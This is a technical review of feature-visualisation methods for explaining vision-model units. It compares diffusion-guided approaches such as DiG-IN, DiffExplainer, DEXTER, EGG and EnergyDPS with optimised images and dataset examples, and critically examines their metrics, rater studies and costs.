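- It follows a text prompt. A text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers called *embeddings*, which influence the noise prediction at every step. To strengthen this influence, the program also makes a prediction with an empty prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two.
- It can run without adding fresh noise along the way, using a procedure called DDIM. The starting noise and the text inputs then completely determine the image.

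With DDIM, the final image is a deterministic function of these inputs, so we can compute how the unit's activation depends on each of them. The methods differ in which input they adjust.

### Adjusting the starting noise and the text inputs

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2024), in *DiG-IN*, adjust nearly everything that goes into Stable Diffusion. For a neuron with activation $s$, they solve

$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)}\; s\Big(D\big(z_0(z_T, (C_t), (\varnothing_t))\big)\Big),$$

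where $z_T$ is the starting latent, $z_0$ the final one and $D$ the decoder. $C_t$ is the embedding of the prompt and $\varnothing_t$ that of the empty prompt. Both can take different values at each step, although normally they stay fixed.

The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so DiG-IN recomputes them as needed.

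The search also needs a sensible starting point. Augustin and colleagues take the training images that activate the neuron most and use a model that can describe pictures to list the objects in them. Stable Diffusion then generates images of each object from the prompt "a photograph of a ...", and the search starts from the prompt whose images activate the neuron most on average. DiG-IN's pictures of neurons therefore start from dataset examples, which an ordinary optimised image doesn't require.

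DiG-IN can also start from a real photograph, much like feature accentuation. It first finds inputs that make Stable Diffusion reproduce the photograph, then adjusts them to raise or lower the activation. It penalises changes to the main object but not to the background. For one neuron that matters to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand to the background and lowering it removed the sand.

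DiG-IN uses other objectives to explain class outputs. One maximises the difference between the probabilities that two classifiers give to the same class, to find images on which they disagree. Another is used to find a small change to a photograph that makes a classifier assign it to a different class.

### Adjusting the embedding of a prompt

DiffExplainer, the method of Pennisi and colleagues, leaves the noise alone and adjusts only the text input. In its simplest form, the prompt consists of a start marker, one learnable embedding $e$ and an end marker. The user can also add fixed words. With "the shape of" in front of the learnable part, for example, the result should show which shapes activate the unit. For an internal neuron, the objective is

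$$e^{*} = \arg\max_e\; \mathbb E_z\big[\,s(G(z, e))\,\big],$$

where $z$ is the starting noise. For a class output, DiffExplainer maximises the average log-probability of the class instead.

DiffExplainer's average over $z$ is an important difference from DiG-IN. Pennisi and colleagues draw new noise at every step of the search, because an embedding optimised for a single $z$ may work only with that noise. DiG-IN's search produces one image, while DiffExplainer's produces an embedding that can be used to generate any number of images. To reduce computation, DiffExplainer uses a faster type of diffusion model that needs fewer than ten steps per image.

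Different noise gives different images, but all from the same prompt embedding. A unit might, for example, have an average activation of 9 for an embedding that produces dog noses and 8 for one that produces car fronts. An embedding that produced some of each would average between 8 and 9, so the search would select the one that produces only noses. DiffExplainer can therefore fail to show half of what a polysemantic unit responds to, as an ordinary optimised image can.

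The optimised embedding doesn't have to match any word, since it can take values between and beyond those of real words. This gives the search more freedom, but nobody can read the resulting prompt.

### Choosing words

DEXTER, by Carnemolla and colleagues, produces a human-readable prompt. It starts with a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___" (a made-up example), and uses the language model BERT to fill them in. Without further guidance, BERT would predict words that are likely in ordinary text. DEXTER therefore puts a few learnable embeddings in front of the sentence and adjusts them until BERT predicts words that make Stable Diffusion generate images that produce strong activations.

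Choosing between words is a problem for gradient ascent, because a small change to the embeddings usually leaves the chosen word the same, so the gradient is zero. DEXTER gets around this with *Gumbel-softmax*, which adds random noise to BERT's word scores and picks the word with the highest score, but computes the gradient as if it had picked a smooth mixture of all the words. This gradient is approximate but good enough to guide the search.

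BERT and Stable Diffusion's text encoder also have different vocabularies. A fixed table translates one into the other, and each word without a counterpart becomes a list of zeros, which tends to steer the search away from it.

Carnemolla and colleagues found that the gradient reaching the learnable embeddings was often too small, since it has to pass through the vision model, the diffusion model and BERT. They added a shortcut that records the average activation each word has produced in each blank. If "dog" has averaged 4 in one blank and "nose" has averaged 9, "nose" becomes the target for that blank, and the embeddings are trained directly to make BERT more likely to choose it. Averaging over all previous attempts prevents one lucky image from determining the target.

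After the search, a vision-language model describes the generated images and summarises them in a written report on the classifier. DEXTER's main purpose is to produce this report, and the images are a step towards it.

DiG-IN gives the search the most freedom, followed by DiffExplainer and then DEXTER. More freedom should make high activations easier to reach, but it probably also allows more patterns that only this vision model responds to.

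### Adding the unit's gradient during generation

*Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) introduces *energy-guided diffusion* (EGG), a method for studying neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain. EGG needs neither a prompt nor a search over inputs. Here $s(x)$ is a neuron's response to an image, as predicted by a network trained on that task. Unlike with most units in vision models, researchers can check the result independently, by showing the generated image to a monkey and recording the real neuron.

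At each step, EGG adjusts the diffusion model's noise prediction in the direction that raises the unit's activation. To find this direction, it computes $s(\hat x_0)$ on the estimated clean image and takes the gradient with respect to the noisy image $x_t$. It uses the clean estimate because the prediction networks were trained on clean images, and training them on noisy ones would have required showing noisy images to the animals. Using the estimate also lets the method work with an ordinary vision model that was not trained on noisy images.

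Pierzchlewicz and colleagues rescale the gradient to a length of 1 and multiply it by a number they call the *energy scale*. Raising the energy scale makes the images look less natural but generally activate the unit more.

EGG still has much in common with activation maximisation. To find the image that excites a neuron most, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues fixed the overall contrast, generated three images and kept the one with the highest activation.

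### What EnergyDPS samples

Zhou and colleagues also add the unit's gradient at each step, but they begin by specifying the distribution from which the images should come. Their problem, introduced earlier, was to find the distribution $q$ that is closest to the distribution $p$ of natural images and has an average activation of at least $m$. The solution is

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[e^{\beta s(x)}\big].$$

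Each image's probability is its natural probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its activation. The number $\beta$ controls how quickly this factor grows, and a higher $m$ requires a larger $\beta$.

A short calculation shows why this is the solution. For any distribution $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb E_q[s] - \log Z(\beta).$$

Choose $\beta$ so that the average activation under $q_\beta$ is exactly $m$, and subtract the same equation with $q_\beta$ in place of $q$. The result is

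$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\big(\mathbb E_q[s] - m\big).$$

If $q$ meets the activation requirement, both terms on the right are non-negative, so no such $q$ is closer to $p$ than $q_\beta$ is.

Zhou and colleagues use this inequality to argue against methods that search for a prompt. If the images from the best prompt have the distribution $q$, they depart from natural images by at least $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$ more than necessary. This is correct, but it doesn't determine the size of the excess, which would be zero if some prompt produced $q_\beta$. The claim that prompts can't express many SAE features therefore needs evidence from experiments. It is also more plausible for DEXTER, which has to use real words, than for DiffExplainer, whose embeddings don't have to correspond to words.

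### One step of EnergyDPS

EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model as a stand-in for $p$. To get from $x_t$ to the slightly less noisy $x_{t-1}$, it does the following:

1. Run the diffusion model on $x_t$ and compute the estimated clean image $\hat x_0$.
2. Take an ordinary denoising step, $x'_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t \hat x_0 + \sigma_t \xi$, where $\xi$ is fresh random noise and the numbers $a_t$, $b_t$ and $\sigma_t$ come from the noise schedule.
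3. Run the vision model on $\hat x_0$ to get the activation $s(\hat x_0)$, and compute its gradient with respect to $x_t$. This gradient passes back through the vision model and then the diffusion model.
4. Add the gradient to the result: $x_{t-1} = x'_{t-1} + \zeta_t\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_t} s(\hat x_0)$, where $\zeta_t$ is a step size.

For the snout unit, $\hat x_0$ might at first be a brown blur. The gradient pushes it slightly towards blurs that could become a muzzle, and the diffusion model fills in matching fur and background. Later steps sharpen the nostrils. The diffusion model keeps pulling the image back towards natural images, so static is much less likely to build up than in gradient ascent on pixels.

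The procedure is an approximation. To sample from $q_\beta$ exactly, the added gradient would have to be

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \mathbb E\big[\,e^{\beta s(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_t\,\big],$$

which averages over all the clean images that $x_t$ could have come from. EnergyDPS uses only their average, $\hat x_0$. The two gradients agree if the unit is linear and the images are Gaussian, but they can differ a lot for a real unit.

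Suppose half of the possible clean images contain a nose and have an activation of 10, while the other half have an activation of 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the logarithm in the exact formula is about 4.3. The average image contains only a faint nose. If its activation is 1, $\beta s(\hat x_0)$ is 0.5. This error should be largest in the early steps, when the overall content of the image is not yet determined. Zhou and colleagues prove that EnergyDPS samples from its target under conditions they call mild, but one should expect some error with a deep network.

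EGG does not target $q_\beta$, even approximately, because it rescales the gradient of the unit's activation to length 1. The gradient therefore has the same strength whether the activation is rising steeply or hardly changing.

### One best image or many samples

For the snout unit that also responds to car fronts, the single best image showed only noses. EnergyDPS instead produces images in proportion to their probability under $q_\beta$. Suppose that every image of a nose has an activation of 14 and every image of a car front an activation of 13, and that car fronts are ten times as common in natural images. The odds of noses to car fronts are then

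$$e^{14\beta} : 10\,e^{13\beta} = e^{\beta} : 10.$$

With $\beta = 1$, about 21% of the samples that show a nose or a car front would show noses and 79% would show car fronts, so a few samples would probably include both. With $\beta = 5$, about 94% would show noses. As $\beta$ grows further, the car fronts disappear and EnergyDPS behaves like a search for the maximum. It can therefore avoid the weakness of a single optimum only with a moderate $\beta$.

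The proportions also depend on how often each thing appears in the diffusion model's training data. A viewer who sees mostly car fronts might conclude that the unit responds most strongly to them, although it responds slightly more strongly to noses.

### Which units the methods explain

All these methods need only a number $s(x)$ with a usable gradient, so in principle each of them could explain any unit. In practice, researchers developed and tested them for different ones:

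| Method | What it adjusts | Class outputs | Internal units |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGN-AM | Code of a generator | Yes | Neurons in all hidden layers |
| PPGN | Code, with a learned prior | Yes, and captions | Neurons in a convolutional layer |
| DiG-IN | Starting latent and text inputs | Yes | Neurons in the last layer before the class outputs |
| DiffExplainer | Embedding of a prompt | Yes | Neurons, mainly in the last layer before the class outputs |
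| DEXTER | Words of a prompt | Yes, its main use | Neurons in the last layer before the class outputs |
| EGG | Image during generation | No | Predicted responses of V4 neurons |
| EnergyDPS | Image during generation | No | Transcoder features of DINOv3 |

Zhou and colleagues classify DiffExplainer and DEXTER as methods for explaining tasks such as classification. That is their main use, but both also have an objective for internal neurons, which does not include a class label.

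Their criticism fits one use of DiffExplainer better. To find out whether a classifier relies on irrelevant features, Pennisi and colleagues maximise a neuron's activation and the log-probability of a class together. They do this because a neuron in a late layer usually contributes to several classes, so maximising its activation alone might produce an image unrelated to the chosen class. The resulting image depends on both the neuron and the class output, so it may misrepresent what the neuron responds to on its own.

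## How do optimised images fare in direct comparisons?

All five diffusion methods have been compared with optimised images by their own developers. The diffusion images usually score higher for image quality, but some optimised images reach much higher activations. Most of the optimisation baselines are about ten years old or poorly documented. Only Zhou and colleagues brought a large set of internal units to similar activations before comparing the images.

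### Which images look like good photographs?

Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER with four earlier methods using *CLIP-IQA*, a quality score based on CLIP's measure of how similar an image is to a text. If $c_+$ is the image's similarity to "Good photo." and $c_-$ its similarity to "Bad photo.", the score is

$$\frac{e^{\kappa c_+}}{e^{\kappa c_+} + e^{\kappa c_-}},$$

where $\kappa$ is a scaling factor, usually about 100. An image equally similar to both texts scores 0.5. The score is very sensitive: a difference in similarity of 0.015 gives 0.82, and a difference of 0.0275 gives 0.94. Carnemolla and colleagues also used a variant of their own, Semantic CLIP-IQA, which adds the name of the class to both texts. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

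| Method | Image prior | CLIP-IQA | Semantic CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yosinski and colleagues | Hand-written | 0.37 ± 0.19 | 0.33 ± 0.23 |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | Hand-written | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.72 ± 0.15 |
| DGN-AM | GAN | 0.74 ± 0.21 | 0.57 ± 0.30 |
| DiffExplainer | Diffusion model | 0.89 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 0.05 |
| DEXTER | Diffusion model | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.03 |

On plain CLIP-IQA, DiffExplainer and Mahendran and Vedaldi's method differ by only 0.07, about half the standard deviation of the older method's scores, although Carnemolla and colleagues see a large gap between the diffusion methods and everything older. The two methods with hand-written priors differ by 0.45, so the choice of optimised-image baseline matters far more on this metric than the step from optimisation to diffusion. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, which uses a total variation penalty, even scored higher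 than DGN-AM, which uses a trained generator. The gap between the diffusion methods and the older ones is clearer on the semantic variant of CLIP-IQA.

The baselines date from 2015 and 2016. The table includes neither the Fourier recipe of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert nor MACO, although both came out years before DEXTER. It also reports no activations, so an image could get a high score without activating the unit at all.

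The score particularly favours Stable Diffusion. The generator is conditioned through CLIP's text encoder, and DEXTER's prompts begin with "a picture of a", so its images should score well as good photographs under CLIP. The semantic variant is also a weak test of whether the image shows the right class, because both texts contain the class name. An image without the object is less similar to both, so the score may hardly change.

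Another experiment by Carnemolla and colleagues shows why photographic quality and a high class score are not enough, even together. They generated 100 images for each of 30 classes and counted how many activated the intended class. For 15 classes that the classifier recognises by features of the object itself, a prompt containing only the class name succeeded for 86 of the 100 images on average, and DEXTER's optimised prompt succeeded for 88. For 15 classes that it recognises by incidental features, such as the background, the averages were 43 and 63. A prompt containing only the class name produces realistic images that often activate the class output, even though they are made without using the classifier. DEXTER's search helps mainly with the second group.

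### Comparisons with "feature attack"

Pennisi and colleagues compared DiffExplainer's images for CaffeNet classes by eye with those of the same three older methods. They found their own images the clearest, but were more interested in a difference in content. For "bee", DGN-AM produced bees, while DiffExplainer produced flowers. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer showed dogs, snow and trees, but no sled. Pennisi and colleagues concluded that the classifier relies on these surroundings and that DGN-AM hides this because its generator can only produce images similar to its training data.

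This is plausible, but we cannot establish it from the pictures alone. The search for a prompt may have settled on flowers even though bees would activate the output more, and Pennisi and colleagues acknowledge that their search sometimes gets stuck, depending on its random start. Comparing how strongly the two images activate the output would help. An image optimised without a generator would also help, since it could not contain the biases of either the GAN or Stable Diffusion.

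They also compared DiffExplainer with *feature attack* in a study of 100 graduate students in computer science. Feature attack is a simple form of activation maximisation that starts from a photograph and changes its pixels to raise the activation of one neuron. The students saw real photographs with the relevant parts highlighted and rated how much each explanation resembled those parts, from 1 to 5. DiffExplainer averaged 3.08 and feature attack 2.40, a statistically significant difference.

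The study used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Such networks tend to give cleaner optimised images, which probably helped feature attack. The task helped DiffExplainer, because images that look like photographs have an advantage when people compare them with photographs. An attribution method produced the highlighting, so the ratings measure agreement with another explanation, which may itself be wrong.

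Augustin and colleagues used feature attack as a baseline for DiG-IN and reported activations. They picked two neurons that respond to things in the background and started from two test photographs for each. The numbers in brackets are the classifier's confidence in the class.

| Neuron and class | Photograph | DiG-IN | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870, fiddler crab | 2.24 (0.93) | 5.74 (0.99) | 9.76 (0.00) |
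| 870, fiddler crab | 1.31 (0.86) | 3.10 (0.95) | 10.06 (0.00) |
| 565, prairie chicken | 3.23 (0.87) | 5.88 (0.97) | 14.07 (0.62) |
| 565, prairie chicken | 3.28 (0.57) | 6.78 (0.80) | 14.51 (0.80) |

Feature attack reached 1.7 to 3.2 times the activation of DiG-IN. Augustin and colleagues still prefer their own images, which show more sand around the crab or more dry grass around the bird, while the optimised images contain mostly artificial patterns. They also criticise feature attack for lowering the classifier's confidence in the class. This second criticism is weak because DiG-IN penalised changes to the animal, so the classifier could be expected to still recognise a crab. An image meant to explain neuron 870 also does not need to contain a crab.

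The first criticism is stronger, but the two methods were compared at different activations of neuron 870. DiG-IN might also have produced strange images at an activation of 10, and feature attack might have produced less strange ones at 5.

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues avoided part of this problem when they compared EGG with gradient ascent on models of V4 neurons in macaques. EGG's images activated the model used in the search about as strongly as the optimised images did. They activated models of the same neurons with a different architecture more strongly than the optimised images did. Images score poorly on this second test if they rely on the quirks of one model, and looking like a photograph doesn't raise their score. This suits neuroscientists, who want images that activate the animal's neuron.

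### One hundred features at similar activation

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS against DiffExplainer and MACO on features of a transcoder, which they had trained on layer 20 of a DINOv3 model using a million ImageNet photographs. For each feature, they found the four photographs that activated it most, then tuned each method to reach a similar activation, so that no method could produce more realistic images simply by activating the feature less.

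The methods' activations were approximately matched. Over 100 features, drawn at random from those with high activations, the average activation was 16.5 for MACO, 15.3 for DiffExplainer and 16.2 for EnergyDPS. The order varied between individual features. On feature 9863, which seems to respond to wing-like shapes, MACO had the lowest activation and DiffExplainer the highest.

They scored the images with two measures that need no reference photograph. *QualiCLIP* is a version of CLIP trained to notice when someone has artificially degraded an image. *NRQM* is older and was designed to predict how people would rate photographs that a program had enlarged. Higher is better for both. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on features from an earlier and a later layer:

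| Measure | Method | Layer 5 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QualiCLIP | MACO | 0.444 | 0.423 | 0.427 |
| | DiffExplainer | 0.353 | 0.326 | 0.317 |
| | EnergyDPS | 0.719 | 0.579 | 0.428 |
| NRQM | MACO | 5.43 | 4.49 | 4.46 |
| | DiffExplainer | 6.83 | 6.75 | 5.86 |
| | EnergyDPS | 8.05 | 6.78 | 7.87 |

EnergyDPS has the highest score in every column, but some of its leads are tiny. It beats MACO by 0.001 on QualiCLIP at layer 25, and DiffExplainer by 0.04 on NRQM at layer 20. Zhou and colleagues swap the two baselines when they describe the layer 20 NRQM result in their text, saying that EnergyDPS is comparable to MACO and higher than DiffExplainer. In their table, DiffExplainer nearly ties with EnergyDPS, and MACO is far behind.

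At all three layers, MACO scores better than DiffExplainer on QualiCLIP but worse on NRQM. For these two methods, whether a diffusion model makes the pictures more realistic than pixel-level optimisation therefore depends on which score you trust. NRQM scores also vary a lot between features. MACO's images scored 8.16 for feature 9863, close to EnergyDPS's 8.86 and more than double DiffExplainer's 3.89, but only 3.76 for feature 4831.

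DEXTER had the best CLIP-IQA score in Carnemolla and colleagues' table, but when Zhou and colleagues tried it on feature 9863, its highest activation was 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. This result supports their claim that words cannot express some features, although it comes from one run on one feature. It doesn't support the same claim about DiffExplainer, whose optimised embedding reached 16.5 on that feature.

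### What the raters thought

Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, also rated the images for the 100 features of layer 20. For each feature and method, they saw a grid of four images without the method's name. They described what the images had in common and rated how clearly it was visible, from 1 (not really visible) to 4 (very clear).

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
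|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Human average in the main text | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Average of all four humans | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |

The human averages in Zhou and colleagues' main text match the average ratings of only the first three people. With the fourth included, EnergyDPS still leads comfortably, but MACO moves from slightly behind DiffExplainer to clearly ahead of it. Gemini and three of the four people rated MACO's images above DiffExplainer's.

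All six raters put EnergyDPS first, which is the strongest result in its favour. The size of its lead over MACO depends heavily on Human 3, who gave nearly every MACO grid the lowest possible rating. The lead is 0.86 points with all four people, 0.30 without Human 3, and 0.13 for Human 1 alone. These differences suggest that people used the scale differently, and four people are too few to average this out.

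Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely the raters' descriptions agreed. They converted each description into a CLIP text embedding and computed the variance of the embeddings, giving more weight to descriptions with higher ratings. The raters agreed slightly more about what EnergyDPS's images showed (variance 0.251) than about DiffExplainer's (0.264) or MACO's (0.292).

The raters judged whether the four images shared something clear, but nobody checked whether the feature responds to it. Four lifelike pictures of dogs would get a high rating even for a feature that responds to lawns. The raters also saw no dataset examples, so there is no way to tell how close 2.88 is to the rating real photographs would get.

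GPT-5.4 also rated EnergyDPS images for 100 single neurons, which averaged 2.24, compared with 2.90 for transcoder features. This 0.66 gap is not much smaller than EnergyDPS's 0.81 lead over MACO with the same rater. A diffusion method tested on transcoder features could therefore score considerably higher than an older method tested on single neurons, even if the methods were equally good.

### What the quality scores reward

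CLIP-IQA, QualiCLIP and NRQM all judge an image by how it looks. None of them involves the network under study.

Zhou and colleagues replaced EnergyDPS's diffusion model, which was trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. Most features of a general vision model have nothing to do with faces, so the new generator is a poor tool for explaining them. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.579 to 0.479, and Zhou and colleagues rightly conclude that a narrow generator can distort the explanation. But the NRQM score fell only from 6.78 to 6.74, and on both measures the face generator still did better than MACO, which optimises images without a generator and has a QualiCLIP score of 0.423. This is strong evidence that these scores don't measure how well an image explains a feature.

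The scores also don't measure interpretability as Zhou and colleagues define it, which concerns a whole distribution of images. QualiCLIP and NRQM are computed on one image at a time, so a method that produced the same excellent photograph every time would score very well.

They measured a distance between distributions only for EnergyDPS, on feature 81, which seems to respond to heart shapes. They used the *KID*, a metric similar to the FID, to compare 2,000 guided images with 2,000 images that the diffusion model generated freely. Two sets of freely generated images had a KID of 0.32. With guidance, the KID was 29.7 at an average activation of 6.2, 49.5 at 10.3 and 64.7 at 16.2. Raising the activation therefore moves diffusion images away from ordinary ones too. Without the same figures for MACO, we can't tell which method loses more realism at a given activation.

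### Was the baseline a fair one?

It is unclear which method Zhou and colleagues ran under the name MACO. They cite Fel and colleagues, who use the abbreviation for magnitude constrained optimisation, but their own appendix expands it as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization". The appendix describes 1,000 steps of gradient ascent on pixels, with some means of keeping the activation stable under simple transformations. It does not mention phases or fixed magnitudes, which are the basis of the published method.

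This may be only a careless description of the correct code. But Zhou and colleagues also report that the optimised images often had high-frequency artefacts. The published MACO limits fine detail to the amount in an average photograph, although that detail can still form visible patterns. The artefacts are therefore a further hint that Zhou and colleagues optimised the pixels directly. If so, their baseline is closer to the methods of 2015 than to MACO, and the comparison provides little evidence about MACO.

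The way they computed the activation may also have put optimisation at a disadvantage. A transcoder feature has a separate response $A_{u,v}$ at each position of a 16 by 16 grid. Zhou and colleagues reduced these to one number with

$$s(x) = 0.3\,\max_{u,v} A_{u,v}(x) \;+\; 0.7\cdot\frac{1}{256}\sum_{u,v}\max\big(A_{u,v}(x),\,0\big).$$

An image with a single response of 50 and zeros elsewhere scores $0.3 \times 50 + 0.7 \times 50/256 \approx 15.1$, the same as an image with a response of 15.1 at every position. An image covered with snouts that each produce a moderate response can therefore score as well as an image with one snout that produces a strong response. A diffusion model is less likely to produce the covered image because photographs rarely look that way, but little prevents gradient ascent on pixels from producing it. Zhou and colleagues report that the mixture reduced repetitive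 textures compared with using the maximum alone. This is surprising given the formula, and it may not hold equally for all three methods.

EnergyDPS had another advantage because its diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the photographs for the transcoder. Zhou and colleagues argue instead that the comparison put EnergyDPS at a disadvantage, since DiffExplainer could use Stable Diffusion, a stronger generator that follows text. This is a fair point about DiffExplainer, but it doesn't apply to the comparison with MACO.

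The unfairness is easiest to see in a small test with points in a plane instead of images. "Natural" points lie in four round clusters centred on $(\pm 2, \pm 2)$, and the activation depends only on a point's direction from the origin:

$$s(x) = 4\big[1 - \cos(\theta(x) - \pi/4)\big].$$

The activation is 0 towards the upper right and 8 towards the lower left. Zhou and colleagues tuned each method to reach an average activation of 5, 6 or 7, then measured how far the points it produced were from the clusters. Optimisation with a regulariser produced points far from the clusters, while EnergyDPS produced the closest points.

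The regulariser was $R(x) = -x_2$, where $x_2$ is the vertical coordinate, so maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ means maximising $s(x) + \lambda x_2$. Since $s$ never exceeds 8 but $x_2$ can grow without limit, the best point for any positive $\lambda$ lies infinitely far up, away from all four clusters. EnergyDPS, by contrast, used the exact gradient of the clusters' log density. The test shows that a regulariser unrelated to the natural distribution gives unnatural results, which few people would dispute. A fairer test would have used $-\log p(x)$ as the regulariser, since the formula for $p$ was available.

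None of the five comparisons includes VITAL, although Zhou and colleagues list it among the activation-maximisation methods they criticise. VITAL would have been a much harder baseline to beat. It outperformed MACO by a wide margin in its developers' tests and can use dataset examples, which Zhou and colleagues had already collected for every feature.

### Time and memory

Zhou and colleagues measured the cost per image on one Nvidia H100, a graphics processor for data centres:

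| Method | Seconds per image | Memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset search | 4,252 | 3,865 |
| MACO | 48 | 7,765 |
| EnergyDPS | 96 | 14,567 |
| DiffExplainer | 217 | 26,471 |

EnergyDPS takes twice as long as the same paper's version of MACO and uses nearly twice the memory, because the gradient has to pass through the diffusion model as well as the vision model. DiffExplainer needs more time and memory than EnergyDPS.

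The time reported for dataset search is misleading. Zhou and colleagues count the whole time needed to run all of ImageNet through the network, about 71 minutes, as the time for a single feature. But one pass produces the activations of every feature, and a program can keep the best four photographs for each as it goes. Their transcoder has at least 9,863 features, judging by the numbering, so finding dataset examples for all of them takes about 0.4 seconds per feature. That makes dataset search by far the fastest method for a whole dictionary. It is the slowest only for someone who wants to look at a few features. At four images per feature, EnergyDPS takes longer than the full scan for twelve or more features.

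For methods that search for a prompt, the average time per image also depends on how many images one wants. DiffExplainer takes most of its time to find an embedding, which can then be used to produce more images quickly. DEXTER reportedly takes about ten minutes per class for the search, on three H100s, and then about 15 seconds for 100 images and the written report. EnergyDPS and MACO start again for every image. For the four images per feature that the raters saw, MACO would need about 190 seconds and EnergyDPS about 380. DiffExplainer might need little more than 217 seconds, which would make it faster than EnergyDPS.

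The number of steps also affects the speed comparison. Zhou and colleagues ran their baseline for 1,000 steps, whereas Fel and colleagues used 256 for the published MACO. If the time is proportional to the number of steps, 256 would take about 12 seconds, and EnergyDPS would take eight times as long as the baseline instead of twice as long. In the V4 experiments, however, gradient ascent took 4.7 times as much computing time as EGG, a diffusion method.

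## Do optimised images help people predict a unit's responses?

Three studies published between 2020 and 2023 tested whether images optimised with the method in *Feature Visualization* help people predict a unit's responses. The images helped somewhat, but photographs that strongly activate the unit helped at least as much in every study, and usually much more. Participants' predictions could be checked against the network's responses, unlike the clarity ratings that people gave to images from EnergyDPS, DiffExplainer and MACO.

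### Why clarity is not enough

A rater can give lifelike pictures of dogs on grass a high score for clarity even if the unit responds to the grass. If we then show that rater a photograph of a dog on a sofa and one of an empty lawn and ask which activates the unit more, they will probably choose the dog and be wrong.

People's confidence is also a poor guide to what they have understood. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) explained SAE features of six vision transformers to 377 people. In one task, people described a feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In another, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. DINOv2's features received the highest confidence (3.68) but the lowest click score, 71 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The highest click score was 86, for a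 model whose features received slightly lower confidence.

According to Szokalski and Modrzejewski, there is still no accepted metric for human interpretability. Prediction accuracy at least shows when a convincing image has misled people, though it doesn't measure everything we might want from an explanation.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) introduced the task that most later work builds on. One side of the screen shows nine images that give a unit very high activation, and the other shows nine that give it very low activation. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range. The participant chooses the one they think activates the unit more, and then learns whether they were right. Chance accuracy is 50%.

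For the snout unit, the high images might be optimised pictures of noses, and the test photographs might show a spaniel and a bridge. In another condition, the 18 explanatory images are photographs, and the high ones are the unit's dataset examples.

The first experiment covered 45 channels from nine layers of InceptionV1. Ten people familiar with such networks did the task with optimised images, with dataset examples and with no explanatory images. They were close to chance without explanatory images, but were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with dataset examples. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with dataset examples than with optimised images. Borowski and colleagues had included the dataset examples only as a simple baseline and were surprised by the result.

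A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied how many images people saw. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the original comparison online with 260 people, half of whom saw optimised images and half dataset examples (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021). The ± values in the table are two standard errors.

| Experiment | People | Optimised images | Dataset examples |
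|---|---|---|---|
| First, nine high and nine low images | 10 | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, nine high and nine low images | 23 | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, one high image only | 23 | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online repeat, nine high and nine low images | 260 | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

Dataset examples score higher than optimised images in every row of the table. The score for optimised images varies from 82% down to 65% between experiments that used the same number of images, so the first result is probably at the high end of what this method achieves. Expertise is unlikely to explain the drop, because experts and laypeople did not differ significantly in the second experiment.

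Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were chosen because their optimised images looked especially easy to interpret. People did slightly better on these channels, but the difference was not significant for either kind of image. With only ten participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, how clear an optimised image looks seems to be a weak guide to how well people can use it.

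People can answer correctly without fully understanding the unit. Participants said they had relied on colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised when participants chose the right photograph, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

### Covering part of a photograph

The main argument for optimised images is that they separate the features that activate a unit from those that merely appear alongside them. Asking people whether a spaniel or a bridge will activate a snout-detecting unit more strongly hardly tests this, because someone who thinks the unit detects whole dogs will also choose the spaniel.

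The 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues therefore introduced the task with two copies of one photograph, each partly covered by a square. The MACO and VITAL studies later used it too. A program tried every position for the square and kept the two that left the unit's activation highest and lowest. For a photograph of a dog, one copy might hide the nose and the other the ears. Someone who has seen only optimised pictures of noses should know which copy to choose, while someone who has seen photographs of whole dogs might not.

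The study covered 18 channels of InceptionV1. Five groups of 50 people recruited online answered 18 questions each:

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No explanatory images | 60 ± 3% |
| Nine optimised images | 67 ± 4% |
| Nine dataset examples, or either of two variants | 66% to 67% |

One variant mixed five dataset examples with four optimised images. The other showed dataset examples blurred everywhere except the patch that activates the unit most. Only the group without explanatory images differed significantly from the others.

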